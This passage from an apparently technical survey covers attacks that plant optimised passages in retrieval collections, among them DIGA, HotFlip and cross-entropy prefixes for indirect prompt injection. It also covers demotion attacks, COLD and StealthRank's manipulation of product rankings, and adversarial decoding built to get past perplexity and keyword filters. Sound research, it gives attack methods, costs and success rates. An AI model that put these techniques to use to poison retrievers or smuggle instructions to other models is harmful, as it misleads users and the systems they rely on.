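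1. **Starting population.** DIGA fills the first passages with randomly drawn tokens, favouring influential ones.
2. **Fitness.** It scores each passage by the cosine between the passage's embedding and the centroid of the target queries.
3. **Selection.** The fittest passages survive unchanged. DIGA draws the parents of new passages at random, with better odds for fitter ones.
4. **Crossover.** It cuts two parents at a random point and swaps their tails. The join may be ungrammatical, but that hardly affects the score.
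5. **Mutation.** It replaces some tokens in the new passages, mostly those with little influence, and returns to step 2.

The probability of replacing token $i$, whose influence is $s_i$, is

$$P_i = \min\left(\tau\,\frac{C-s_i}{Z}+\gamma,\ 1\right)$$

where $C$ is the highest influence score, $Z$ is the average of $C-s_i$ over the passage, $\tau$ controls how strongly influence matters, and $\gamma$ is a minimum rate. Wang and colleagues set $\tau$ to 1.05 and $\gamma$ to 0.05. For a token of average influence the formula then gives 1.10, which the cap reduces to 1. If their code follows the printed formula, mutation replaces every token of average or lower influence, and a new passage keeps only some of its parents' strongest words.

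The table shows top-20 success rates against GTR-base, a retriever that uses cosine similarity. The last column gives HotFlip's running time as a multiple of DIGA's.

| Collection | HotFlip, 1 passage | DIGA, 1 passage | HotFlip, 50 passages | DIGA, 50 passages | HotFlip's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFCorpus (medicine) | 58.8% | 10.8% | 71.2% | 44.3% | 8.6× |
| FiQA | 1.9% | 0.0% | 25.2% | 14.3% | 9.3× |
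| SCIDOCS | 1.8% | 0.9% | 14.3% | 20.3% | 8.4× |
| Natural Questions | 1.3% | 0.0% | 9.6% | 5.2% | 6.5× |

HotFlip outperformed DIGA in every comparison except SCIDOCS with 50 passages, even though Wang and colleagues had cut its search to a twentieth of the original length to save time. The SCIDOCS result is uncertain because that collection has no separate training queries, so both attacks were given the test queries, and because elsewhere the paper reports DIGA's rate in the same set-up as 30.1%.

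DIGA used between a sixth and a tenth of HotFlip's GPU memory and was much faster, but avoiding gradients may not explain all of the speedup. DIGA compares each passage with one centroid, while this version of HotFlip works with batches of 64 queries. Using a centroid later made HotFlip about 16 times faster, a larger saving than any in the table.

The attack's success also depends heavily on the starting tokens. When Wang and colleagues filled the first population with tokens chosen without regard to influence, the success rate on NFCorpus fell from 44.3% to 15.4%.

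DIGA's passages had lower perplexity under GPT-2 than HotFlip's, probably because HotFlip selects stranger tokens. DIGA's passages were still less fluent than those from Vec2Text, a model trained to reconstruct text from an embedding. DIGA's fitness score does not include fluency, and its crossover step does not take grammar into account, so the output is a list of topical words.

### The cross-entropy method

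*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, January 2026) applied another gradient-free search to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document for a language model to follow. The instructions have no effect unless the retriever finds the document. Without optimisation, the test document never reached the top five in any of 11 collections, so the researchers added a short prefix optimised for one query that the attacker knows in advance. The attacker can obtain embeddings from the retrieval model but not its weights.

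Their search uses the cross-entropy method, an established technique for optimising a score without gradients. For each position in the prefix, it keeps a table with a probability for every token in the vocabulary. All tokens start out equally likely. In each round, the search draws thousands of prefixes from these tables, scores each one together with the rest of the document, and selects the best. It then moves the probabilities towards the tokens that the best prefixes contain:

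$$p_i^{(t+1)}(v) = (1-\alpha)\,p_i^{(t)}(v) + \alpha\,\hat{p}_i(v)$$

Here $p_i^{(t)}(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $i$ in round $t$, and $\hat{p}_i(v)$ is the share of the best prefixes that have $v$ at that position. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.01, appears in 30% of the best prefixes, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. Its new probability is 0.155, so the attack will try it about 15 times as often in the next round.

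The method treats positions as independent, which ignores how neighbouring words combine. Chang and colleagues justify this by the same insensitivity to word order that DIGA relies on. They also prove that if each token adds a fixed amount to the score, the number of rounds needed to get close to the best prefix grows only logarithmically with vocabulary size. Real encoders do not add up token scores, so the proof at most partly explains why the search works.

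Chang and colleagues planted one document for each of 100 queries per collection and measured how often these documents reached the top five. The retriever was GTE-ModernBERT, an open model with 139 million parameters.

| Collection | 3-token prefix | 5-token prefix | 10-token prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFCorpus | 94.0% | 100% | 100% |
| SciFact | 77.8% | 98.6% | 100% |
| DBPedia | 45.8% | 91.4% | 100% |
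| HotpotQA | 11.4% | 80.4% | 100% |
| SCIDOCS | 24.0% | 78.2% | 100% |
| FEVER | 10.2% | 62.4% | 99.8% |
| Natural Questions | 7.0% | 48.8% | 98.6% |
| FiQA | 31.6% | 73.4% | 97.8% |
| TREC-COVID | 0.4% | 7.6% | 87.6% |
| ArguAna | 1.8% | 16.6% | 77.5% |
| MS MARCO | 7.9% | 35.3% | 74.0% |

The attack tended to succeed when the genuine documents matched the query less closely. On MS MARCO, the fifth-best genuine document had an average similarity to the query of 0.75 when the attack succeeded and 0.82 when it failed. On NFCorpus, where the attack always succeeded, the average was about 0.64. Collection size does not explain the differences, since a ten-token prefix almost always succeeded on FEVER, which has 5.4 million documents, while ArguAna, one of the smaller collections, was among the hardest to attack.

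Repeating the query at the start of the document, the usual black-box method, worked less well and reached only about 20% on ArguAna. Chang and colleagues did not run a gradient attack, partly because an earlier study had found that gradient search worked about as well as repeating the query. But GASLITE, a gradient attack, beat repeating the query on every retriever Ben-Tov and Sharif tested.

Chang and colleagues also attacked eight embedding models on FiQA: GTE-ModernBERT, Contriever-ms, three sizes of Qwen3-Embedding, and commercial models from OpenAI, Voyage AI and Alibaba. They describe the results as near-perfect for all eight, though the rate for OpenAI's model was 80%. They conclude that stronger embedders are no safer.

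This conclusion holds for attacks on a single known query, which is the easiest target. When nearly every attack succeeds, the test cannot show which models are harder to attack. Models do differ when the target is broader. In the 2026 HotFlip tests by Li and colleagues, success rates on HotpotQA ranged from 0% to 99.5%.

The results also qualify the claim that word order hardly matters. When Chang and colleagues scattered the prefix's tokens at random through the document, success stayed above 90% for GTE-ModernBERT and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model but dropped from 80% to 6% for OpenAI's model. Tokens optimised for the end of the document instead of the start still succeeded against OpenAI's model 60% of the time.

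### TROPT and unseen queries on a commercial model

In June 2026, Ben-Tov and Sharif released *TROPT*, an open-source toolkit that lets researchers run the same search method on different kinds of models. They tested a commercial model on queries the attacker had not seen, because an attacker seldom knows a user's exact words.

They planted ten passages in the 8.8-million-passage MS MARCO collection, each with a fixed hostile message about Harry Potter followed by optimised tokens. They used 61 queries about Harry Potter to write the passages and 62 others to test them. They attacked the open model E5 with GASLITE, which uses gradients. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small is available only through an API, so they attacked it with a random search that replaces blocks of neighbouring tokens and keeps the changes that help.

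The passages reached the top ten for 72% of the 62 test queries on one model and 76% on the other, a difference of only two or three queries. The result shows that an attacker can get passages into the top ten for most unseen queries about a topic on a commercial embedder using only its embeddings. However, it covers one topic, and because the two models differ, it does not measure how much the lack of gradients weakens the attack.

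In a separate benchmark in the same work, Ben-Tov and Sharif compared 14 search methods more fairly by giving them equal computing budgets. They used eight topics and four open embedding models, including the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-Embedding. The three best methods all used gradients. On a language-model task where the ranking was very similar, the best gradient-free method finished close behind the third of these. That method is a copy of the top one, with random numbers in place of the gradient.

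### Pushing a document down the ranking

An attacker may also want to hide a useful document. *Someone Hid It!* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack for someone who can add a few words to a page, as a Wikipedia contributor can, but does not know the queries, the collection or the retriever. Unlike in the attacks above, the attacker cannot obtain embeddings from the target retriever. The attack uses gradients from a surrogate model but none from the target.

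A language model first writes several queries that the document might answer. The attack then alternates between two steps. In one, it changes the tokens at the end of the document to lower its similarity to the closest of these queries. In the other, it rewrites the queries to bring them closer to the document again. In symbols, it looks for the altered document $d'$ that solves

$$\min_{d'}\ \max_{X}\ \mathrm{sim}\big(g(d'),\,g(X)\big)$$

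where $g$ is the surrogate's embedding and $X$ ranges over texts on the document's topic. If even the closest such text is far from $d'$, the real query should be far from it too. The attack worked better when $g$ used the surrogate's token embeddings, from before any processing, instead of its final output.

The researchers added ten tokens to every relevant document in four collections from BRIGHT, a benchmark of queries that need reasoning. The table shows the average share of relevant documents among the first 50 results.

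| Retriever | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | 44.2% | 37.5% |
| E5-Mistral | 39.6% | 35.4% |
| Jina v3 | 43.4% | 40.8% |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | 42.8% | 40.5% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 41.9% | 39.9% |
| Granite R2 | 33.4% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3-Embedding, 0.6 billion | 33.3% | 32.9% |

The effect is modest for most retrievers and largest on Qwen1.5-7B, a bigger relative of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model used as the surrogate. The added tokens barely affected Qwen3-Embedding. Li and colleagues suspect that its developers trained it to resist such tokens, but they have no direct evidence.

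Promoting a document without access to the retriever looks much harder. Reversing the objective to raise one unrelated document increased the share of queries that retrieved it in the first 50 results only from 0.2% to 0.6%. To rank high for a query, a document needs an embedding near one particular point, whereas many different changes to the embedding can move it away from its original topic.

### Whether hidden weights protect a retriever

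Keeping a model's weights secret gives little protection when anyone can buy embeddings from it. The attacks on OpenAI's model succeeded for 80% of known queries and roughly three quarters of unseen queries on one topic. Garra and colleagues showed that an attacker can often work out which model a system runs. If the model is commercial, the attacker can then buy access to it and search without gradients.

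Attacks on queries about any subject are less convincing without gradients. DIGA's 50 passages reached only 5.2% of Natural Questions queries, and nobody has yet run a stronger gradient-free search on such a broad target. The retriever itself probably accounts for much of the low rate, since HotFlip reached only 9.6% on the same one.

The searches require many model calls but are affordable. The cross-entropy method makes up to 150,000 calls per target query, which cost less than a dollar on every commercial model Chang and colleagues priced. In tests by Su and colleagues, random substitution scored 300,000 candidate texts per passage, while DIGA's main stage scores about 20,000. The original HotFlip attack scored 500,000, although each of its passages covered thousands of queries. Limiting users' requests to a search engine would not stop these attacks, because the attacker can query the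 company that sells the embeddings directly.

*DeRAG* (2025) uses a gradient-free search to add a few tokens to the user's prompt instead of to a document. It compares this search with a gradient-based method, which converged in the fewest steps but always added the maximum of five tokens, while some versions of the gradient-free search needed fewer tokens.

Secrecy protects a retriever more when the attacker cannot get its embeddings and has to write the text for another model. Earlier experiments found that HotFlip's passages almost never work on a retriever they were not written for. Su and colleagues measured success rates of 38.4% for passages written for one DPR model and tested on the other, 28.5% from ANCE to Contriever, and close to zero for several other pairs. This test was probably easier than the one in their main results, because HotFlip's success rate on the DPR model its passages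 were written for was 84.2%, compared with 5.4% in the main results. When Wang and colleagues took 50 passages written for GTR-base and tested them on ANCE, using NFCorpus, HotFlip's success rate fell from 71.2% to zero and DIGA's from 44.3% to 7.3%.

Chang and colleagues' single-query prefixes transferred much better between models. Prefixes made for one Qwen model worked well on others in the family, though those made for the smallest Qwen model succeeded only 10% of the time on OpenAI's model. Prefixes made for OpenAI's model succeeded 74% of the time on average across the eight models. Single-query prefixes probably transfer better because they contain words from the query or close to it, which any competent retriever gives weight. Most of the words in the paper's printed example are of this kind. A passage written for thousands of unrelated queries can't match the wording of each one,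 so it depends more on the quirks of one model.

None of these searches eliminated unnatural text. Chang and colleagues found that their adversarial documents had higher perplexity than genuine ones, although repeating the text got them past a perplexity filter. The demotion attack raised the perplexity of every document it changed, but its ten strange tokens are only a small part of a long page. A filter strict enough to remove the 100 genuine documents with the highest perplexity, about 0.2% of each collection, would have caught between 2.7% and 11.4% of the altered ones.

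A fluency requirement is easier to add to an attack that uses no gradients. GASLITE needed a specially trained GPT-2 for this, but a search that only compares finished texts can score fluency with any language model, whatever its tokenizer.

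## Energy-guided decoding, from controlled writing in 2022 to retrieval in 2024 and 2025

Controlled text generation is the problem of getting a language model to write fluent text that also meets some other requirement. Researchers studied it for harmless purposes, such as completing a story or writing a sentence around given keywords. One of their methods, energy-guided decoding, combines all the requirements in a single score, the energy, and follows the gradient of that score towards a better text. An attacker could in principle add similarity to a set of queries as another requirement and get readable adversarial passages, but so far this has worked poorly against dense retrievers.

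### How COLD turns requirements into text

A language model normally writes from left to right and cannot go back to change an early word to meet a later requirement. *COLD Decoding* (Qin, Welleck and colleagues, 2022), short for constrained decoding with Langevin dynamics, introduced a method that adjusts every position of a text at once.

Each requirement $i$ has a function $f_i$, which is higher the better a text $y$ meets it, and a weight $\lambda_i$, which sets how much it counts. The energy is the weighted sum with its sign reversed, so lower is better:

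$$E(y) = -\sum_i \lambda_i f_i(y)$$

COLD treats writing as sampling a text with probability $p(y) = e^{-E(y)}/Z$, so texts with lower energy are more likely. The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Computing it would require summing over every possible text, so COLD has to sample without knowing $Z$.

COLD works with mixtures of words so that gradients can guide its sampling, as Song and colleagues did for their collisions in 2020. It keeps a soft sequence $\tilde{y}$, which has one number (a logit) for every vocabulary token at every position. With 30 positions and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the sequence contains 1.5 million numbers.

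COLD starts from the logits of an ordinary text by the language model and updates all of them with Langevin dynamics, a sampling method that combines gradient steps with random noise:

$$\tilde{y}^{(n+1)} = \tilde{y}^{(n)} - \eta\,\nabla_{\tilde{y}} E(\tilde{y}^{(n)}) + \epsilon^{(n)}$$

$\eta$ is the step size and $\epsilon^{(n)}$ is the noise at step $n$. Without noise, this would be gradient descent, which can get stuck at a mediocre text when reaching a much better one requires several changes at once. Qin and colleagues ran 2,000 steps and reduced the noise in stages, so the search explores widely at first and then settles. The noise also makes repeated runs produce different texts, so the user can keep the best.

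The fluency term compares each soft position with what the language model would predict there:

$$f_{\text{LM}}(\tilde{y}) = \sum_{t}\sum_{v} p_{\text{LM}}(v \mid \tilde{y}_{<t})\,\log \mathrm{softmax}(\tilde{y}_t)(v)$$

The inner sum runs over all vocabulary tokens $v$, and $\tilde{y}_{<t}$ is the sequence of soft positions before position $t$. Suppose the model assigns probability 0.8 to "sea" and 0.2 to "lake". A soft position with the same probabilities scores −0.50, an even split scores −0.69, and a position with 95% on "lake" scores −2.41. The term therefore pulls every position towards the model's predictions, though the other terms may pull it elsewhere.

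The last stage turns the soft sequence into words. COLD works from left to right. At each position, it takes the language model's $k$ most likely next tokens given the words chosen so far, and picks the one with the highest logit in the soft sequence. Taking the highest-logit token from the whole vocabulary often gives broken text, because the other requirements have left tokens at different positions that don't fit together.

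In a test of writing sentences around given keywords, COLD included 94.5% of the keywords, compared with 91.0% for NeuroLogic, a beam search designed for that task. COLD's sentences were less fluent, with a perplexity of 55 and a human rating of 2.07 out of 3, compared with 29 and 2.53 for NeuroLogic.

The requirements also conflicted. In a task where COLD wrote the missing middle sentence of a story, Qin and colleagues removed three of the energy terms one at a time. Each removal raised the grammar rating, from 4.17 to between 4.35 and 4.61 out of 5, but made the story slightly less coherent. People meet these requirements easily when they write. Being close to the average of many unrelated queries is a much stranger requirement, and there is less reason to expect fluent text that satisfies it.

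### Adding similarity to the energy

Qin and colleagues allow any differentiable score of a soft text as a requirement. For an attack on a retriever, the extra term would be the cosine between the passage's vector and the mean query vector $\bar{q}$:

$$E(\tilde{y}) = -\lambda_{\text{flu}}\, f_{\text{LM}}(\tilde{y}) - \lambda_{\text{sim}} \cos\big(\bar{q},\, E_P(\tilde{y})\big)$$

($E$ without a subscript is the energy, and $E_P$ is the passage encoder, as before.) This objective is nearly the same as in the fluent version of GASLITE. The two methods differ mainly in how they search, since GASLITE swaps real tokens and COLD moves through mixtures of them.

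The weights decide which text comes out. Suppose text A is fluent and fairly close to the queries, while text B is closer but clumsy. For finished texts, the natural log of perplexity can stand in for the fluency penalty. With a fluency weight of 1, the energies are:

| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 40 | 400 |
| Log of perplexity | 3.69 | 5.99 |
| Cosine with the mean query vector | 0.60 | 0.80 |
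| Energy with a similarity weight of 10 | 3.69 − 6.00 = **−2.31** | 5.99 − 8.00 = −2.01 |
| Energy with a similarity weight of 15 | 3.69 − 9.00 = −5.31 | 5.99 − 12.00 = **−6.01** |

Text A has the lower energy at a weight of 10 and text B at a weight of 15. Their energies are equal at a weight of about 11.5, where B's extra similarity offsets its extra perplexity. Lower energy makes a text more likely to be sampled but doesn't guarantee it. If these were the only two texts, a perfect sampler would return A 57% of the time at a weight of 10 and B 67% of the time at a weight of 15.

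By contrast, a perplexity filter with a threshold of 220 removes text B however similar B is to the queries. An attacker using a weighted sum has to find by trial and error a weight that keeps most passages under the threshold, and the right weight may differ between groups of queries. Pynadath and Zhang (2025), in *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing*, report that energy-based methods often struggle to balance fluency against other requirements, even after extensive tuning of the weights.

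### Why retrievers are a hard target for this method

COLD needs the gradient of every term with respect to the same soft sequence. This was easy in Qin and colleagues' tasks because every term used the language model's vocabulary. But a retriever usually has its own vocabulary. BERT's has about 30,000 tokens and GPT-2's about 50,000. "Goalkeeper" may be one token in one vocabulary and two in the other, so the fifth position in one sequence may not match the fifth in the other.

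An attacker with finished text can let each model tokenize the text in its own way. This doesn't work for a soft sequence, because it is not a string and gradients cannot pass through the conversion from tokens to text and back. For this reason, Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov rule out COLD for poisoning RAG systems in *Adversarial Decoding*, the March 2025 revision of their 2024 paper on natural adversarial documents.

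An attacker can get around the mismatch by training a language model on the retriever's vocabulary, as Ben-Tov and Sharif did for GASLITE. In *Joint-GCG*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead carry gradients between vocabularies approximately, for an attack that swaps tokens to influence both the retriever and the language model that writes the answer. They train a small network on the tokens that both vocabularies contain to convert the language model's token embeddings into the retriever's. They can then represent each retriever token as a mixture of language-model tokens and use that mixture to translate the retriever's gradient. To align the positions, they assign each token's gradient to its characters and then average over the characters of each token in the other model.

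A token-swapping attack can tolerate such a rough translation because it tests the shortlisted swaps on the real models before accepting one. COLD follows the gradient for thousands of steps and converts the result into words only at the end, so translation errors could build up unnoticed.

Rounding can also make a passage less similar to the query. In a simple example, the passage is one token, the encoder returns the token's vector unchanged, and the query vector is (1, 0). If two tokens have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), an even mixture of them has the vector (1, 0) and a cosine of 1 with the query. No text corresponds to that mixture, and rounding it to either token lowers the cosine to 0.71. The same loss can occur at every position of a longer passage. COLD's final filter makes the loss larger if neither token is on the language model's list of likely next words.

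Du, Amini and colleagues (2023), in *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation*, found a related flaw in COLD's sampling. COLD is supposed to draw texts with probabilities set by the energy, but its Langevin steps move among all possible vectors, most of which correspond to no text. The energy at those vectors affects where the search goes, so its output follows a different distribution. They confirmed this on a toy language model with two tokens, which is small enough to compute every probability exactly. COLD's distribution was far from the correct one.

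They also tested MuCoLA, a close relative of COLD from *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* (2022). MuCoLA updates token embeddings instead of logits and moves each one back to the nearest real token. With a well-chosen step size, it came close to the correct distribution but never reached it. Samplers that Du and colleagues designed to converge to that distribution generally wrote more fluent text and met the other requirements better. Some of COLD's trouble with fluency therefore comes from its search method, and better weights would not fix that part.

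Pynadath and Zhang also blame the continuous search, because its small updates seldom change many words. Their method uses only real tokens. It uses the gradient to sample a sequence of guide tokens that satisfy the requirement, then has the language model write a new text from left to right, penalizing tokens whose embeddings are far from those of the guide tokens. It then repeats both steps. In tests on sentiment, toxicity and keywords, the method met the requirements better than earlier energy-based methods, with similar or better fluency and in about half the time. They did not test it on retrieval, where the gradient would still have to be mapped between the retriever's vocabulary and the language model's.

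All these methods also need the retriever's gradients, so they cannot attack commercial embedding models. The searches in the previous section could attack those models using only their embeddings.

### COLD against a retriever, October 2024

The only direct measurement comes from the first version of the paper by Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov. They wanted a baseline for their own method, adversarial decoding, which builds a text by beam search and scores real words at each step. They added an embedding-similarity term to the original COLD, but it produced no useful text. They then set the noise to zero and replaced the final top-$k$ step with a beam search, following Song and colleagues. Without noise, the method no longer uses Langevin dynamics, so the variant they measured resembles the 2020 collision attack at least as much as it resembles COLD.

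The researchers tested what they call a trigger attack, in which the attacker plants one document meant to be retrieved for any query prefixed with a chosen name or brand. They used ten triggers, including BMW, Netflix and Marilyn Monroe. For each trigger, they used 128 sampled queries to generate a document of at most 32 tokens, added it to MS MARCO, and tested it on 100 other queries. The retriever was Contriever with cosine similarity. The table gives average success rates.

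| Method | Beam width | Top 1 | Top 10 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence by GPT-4o that repeats the trigger | n/a | 2% | 8% | 22% |
| Modified COLD | 10 | 11% | 22% | 43% |
| HotFlip | 10 | 55% | 69% | 86% |
| Adversarial decoding, no readability score | 10 | 38% | 63% | 85% |
| Adversarial decoding, no readability score | 50 | 53% | 73% | 90% |
| Adversarial decoding, with readability score | 10 | 31% | 57% | 84% |
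| Adversarial decoding, with readability score | 50 | 37% | 64% | 88% |

At the same beam width, the modified COLD ranked first about a fifth as often as HotFlip and about a third as often as adversarial decoding with its readability score. It beat the plain sentence that repeats the trigger, so the gradient helped somewhat.

COLD did worse than its 11% average on most triggers. Its document ranked first for 55% of the Marilyn Monroe queries, 26% of those about the Olympics and none of those about LeBron James, Amazon, the iPhone or Netflix. Without Marilyn Monroe, the average falls to 6%. HotFlip's rates ranged from 21% to 71%.

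The printed samples suggest COLD did not improve readability much with this loss. They contain recognisable phrases about the trigger, which HotFlip's samples mostly lack, but also stray word pieces and sentences that break off. COLD's documents also transferred badly to other retrievers, reaching the top ten for 0.3% of queries on Sentence-T5 and 1.5% on MiniLM, compared with 2.5% and 2.9% for HotFlip's.

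A more careful implementation might do better. Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov ran five rounds of 30 updates, far fewer than the 2,000 steps in the original COLD experiments, and they had designed one of the competing methods. But they tested only Contriever, which is easier to attack than most retrievers. A method that fails on Contriever for four triggers out of ten is unlikely to do well on harder models without substantial changes.

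### StealthRank and language models that rank products

Energy-guided decoding has had more success in a different kind of ranking. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *StealthRank*, attacked language models that receive a shopper's request with a short list of products and write out a ranked recommendation. The attacker adds a passage to one product's description to move it up the list. The energy has three terms:

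- **Ranking.** The negative log-probability that the model begins its answer with the target product, given the added passage.
- **Fluency.** COLD's fluency term with its sign reversed.
- **Banned words.** A penalty for words such as "recommend" or "top", which a keyword filter might look for. (The published formula has the wrong sign, so it would reward these words.)

One language model supplies both the ranking term and the fluency term, so the same soft sequence can be used to compute the whole energy. This avoids the vocabulary problem that hampers COLD on retrievers.

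Tang and colleagues tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on two sets of products, one with ten products per list and one with eight. They compared StealthRank with two earlier attacks: STS, which uses gradients to choose token swaps, and TAP, which has a language model write and refine the added text. The ranks below are averages over the four models. A random ordering would give an average rank of 5.5 for ten products and 4.5 for eight.

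| Attack | Average rank of 10 | Average rank of 8 | Perplexity, lowest to highest model average | Texts with banned words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StealthRank | 1.9 | 2.1 | 51 to 110 | 24% |
| TAP | 3.2 | 2.4 | 13 to 35 | 65% |
| STS | 4.8 | 4.4 | 1,726 to 195,940 | 10% |

StealthRank had the best average rank, although TAP did slightly better on Vicuna, one of the four models, in both sets. TAP's text was also by far the most fluent. The comparison may understate TAP's performance, because Tang and colleagues found that models of this size struggled with its long prompts and often answered in the wrong format.

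It is less clear whether the fluency term keeps StealthRank's text fluent. In a test on coffee machines with one model, average perplexity was 72 with the full energy and 60 with the ranking term alone, a difference well within the spread between runs. The penalty for banned words had a much clearer effect. Among texts that had brought the product to first place during the search, 6% contained such words with the full energy and 62% with the ranking term alone. Raising the penalty's weight increased perplexity to 115, so avoiding these words also made the text somewhat less fluent.

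Low perplexity did not guarantee readable text here either. Several printed texts, including some that brought a product to first place, have missing words and jumbled grammar. In a human study with 183 judgments, people found StealthRank's text more natural than that of STS, but STS produces gibberish and the study did not include TAP. The rankings were also fragile. In two examples, changing one token took the product from first place to not being mentioned.

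These results don't measure an effect on a dense retriever. Tang and colleagues gave the model a fixed list that always contained the target product, and their energy function has no term for embedding similarity. In a real system, a retriever would have to select the edited description before the model saw it.

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, tested StealthRank on a full system with a retriever, a re-ranker and a language model that recommends three products. They used Amazon shopping queries and optimised the attack against Qwen3-8B, which served as both re-ranker and recommender. The attack targeted the product that the re-ranker had originally ranked tenth. With BGE-large, a dense retriever, 79.5% of the edited descriptions stayed in the top ten results. The re-ranker put 6.5% among the five products it passed to the recommender, and 1.0% were recommended.

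The retriever thus removed about a fifth of the documents, probably because text written for a language model weakens a description's match with the query. But retrieval was not the main reason for the failure, since only 2.5% of edited descriptions reached the recommendation even when Yin and colleagues skipped retrieval and placed them directly in the candidate list. They suggest that text optimised to influence the final answer does not also influence the re-ranker in its favour. StealthRank had brought products close to the top in the original experiments, but those used other models and products and had no separate re-ranking stage.

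An attack in which a language model rewrites the description, and tends to repeat the query, did far better in the same system. The dense retriever ranked 98.5% of the attack's documents in the top ten, and 59.0% of the products appeared in the recommendation.

### No direct successor for embedding models

No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to apply energy-guided decoding directly to an embedding model. The closest is *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, which also searches among continuous vectors before producing text but does not use a COLD-style energy to balance fluency against similarity. Its attack runs four times as fast as the fastest HotFlip-based attack.

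Attacks on language-model rankers have partly returned to using real tokens. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025) still aims for both rank and readability but builds its text token by token. It uses gradients to shortlist candidates and then computes their exact scores, much as HotFlip does. It also adjusts the balance between the two goals for each token, because fixed weights tended to favour one too heavily. In the full system that Yin and colleagues tested, it did about as badly as StealthRank, with 1.5% of products reaching the recommendation through the dense retriever.

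Newer retrievers may remove the obstacle of mismatched vocabularies. Qwen3-Embedding is built from the Qwen3 language models and splits text the same way, so a single soft sequence could serve both the fluency and similarity terms. Rounding that sequence to real tokens would still lose similarity, and the attacker would still need the retriever's weights. A beam search over real words avoids both problems and works with any pair of vocabularies, so attackers have little reason to return to soft text.

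## Beam search guided by similarity and readability, 2024 to 2026

Adversarial decoding writes a passage one token at a time and keeps the partial texts that score best at each step on readability and similarity to the target queries. Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov introduced it in October 2024, revised it in March 2025 and published the final version at EACL, a language-processing conference, in March 2026.

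### How adversarial decoding builds a text

The attacker needs embeddings from the target retriever, a sample of the queries to target, and an open language model. In the conference version, Zhang and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B as the language model. The search works as follows:

1. Start from the message the attacker wants to spread. (The first version started from an empty text.)
2. Have the language model propose the ten most likely next tokens for each partial text.
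3. Add each proposed token to its partial text, embed the result, and compute its average cosine similarity to the target queries.
4. Ask the language model whether the extended text is readable, and turn its answer into a number.
5. Add the two scores, keep the best partial texts, and return to step 2 until the text has about 30 new tokens.

With ten partial texts and ten proposals for each, a step produces 100 candidates, and a whole passage requires about 3,000. The HotFlip attack of 2023 scored 500,000 candidates. Writing one document takes less than two minutes on a single GPU.

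Beam search needs no gradients from the retriever because it only compares the scores of texts it has already generated. It also works with mismatched vocabularies, which hamper COLD. It can therefore target a commercial retriever that returns only embeddings. However, it cannot change an early word. It can only drop a partial text that scores badly, so it depends on keeping enough alternatives.

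The total score of a partial text $b$ is

$$S(b) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\cos\big(E_Q(q),\,E_P(b)\big) + \lambda\, r(b)$$

where $Q$ is the sample of queries, $r(b)$ is the readability score and $\lambda$ is its weight, which the first version set to 1.

### Turning "yes" or "no" into a score

A plain yes or no from the language model would be of little use in this sum. Many of the 100 candidates differ by a single token and would get the same answer, which leaves nothing to rank them by. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the logits behind the answer, the raw numbers from which the model computes its token probabilities:

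$$r = \frac{z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}}}{z_{\text{yes}} + z_{\text{no}}}$$

Suppose the logits are 21 for "yes" and 19 for "no". The score is 2/40, or 0.05, and it becomes −0.05 if the two logits trade places. If the score used probabilities instead, the same logits would give "yes" 88% and "no" 12%, a difference of 0.76, which would become −0.76 after the trade. A change that large would outweigh the differences in cosine similarity between candidates, which may be only a few hundredths. Zhang and colleagues found that the attack worked less well with probabilities.

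However, the ratio of raw logits is a makeshift measure. Adding 10 to both logits leaves the model's probabilities unchanged but lowers the score from 0.05 to 0.033. The same score may therefore mean different things for different language models.

Zhang and colleagues also cap the readability score at 0.05, so once a text reaches the cap, only similarity can raise its total. The three invented partial texts below show the effect, with both scores weighted equally.

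| Partial text | Cosine similarity | Readability | Total without cap | Total with cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.66 | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| B | 0.61 | 0.04 | **0.65** | **0.65** |
| C | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

With the cap on readability, B ranks first. Without it, C would rank first because it would get credit for being more readable than it needs to be. Ranking by similarity alone would put A first, even though A is hard to read.

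To find out what the score measures, Zhang and colleagues generated texts with scores close to seven chosen values, using 20 ordinary instructions from a public dataset. GPT-4o and three college students then rated the texts' readability from 0 to 5.

| Readability score | Average rating, GPT-4o | Average rating, students |
|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | 0.30 | 1.55 |
| −0.10 | 0.35 | 1.75 |
| −0.05 | 1.05 | 2.50 |
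| 0.00 | 1.70 | 3.32 |
| 0.05 | 2.10 | 3.92 |
| 0.10 | 2.80 | 4.18 |
| 0.15 | 3.55 | 4.22 |

Both sets of ratings rose with the score at every step. The students were more lenient than GPT-4o, and above the cap their ratings hardly improved. But these texts did not have to be similar to any queries, so the ratings are weak evidence of how readable people would find a planted document. The students were also told to ignore whether a text was complete, although adversarial decoding often stops mid-sentence.

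### Fluent text that makes no sense

A perplexity filter easily catches HotFlip's passages, whose lowest perplexity in the October 2024 tests was 1,308. Zhang and colleagues first tried to get past such a filter with a basic version of their method without the readability score. Because GPT-2 proposed every token, the finished texts had perplexities within the range of genuine documents.

The texts were still nonsense. One about a games console includes the words "Is Xbox the new Xbox for Xboxes in a lot". Both halves of the search probably encourage this repetition. Repeating the name brings the text closer to queries that contain it, and a language model gives a name a higher probability once it has appeared several times. Song and colleagues had found a related weakness in 2020, when they lowered perplexity by filling texts with very common words.

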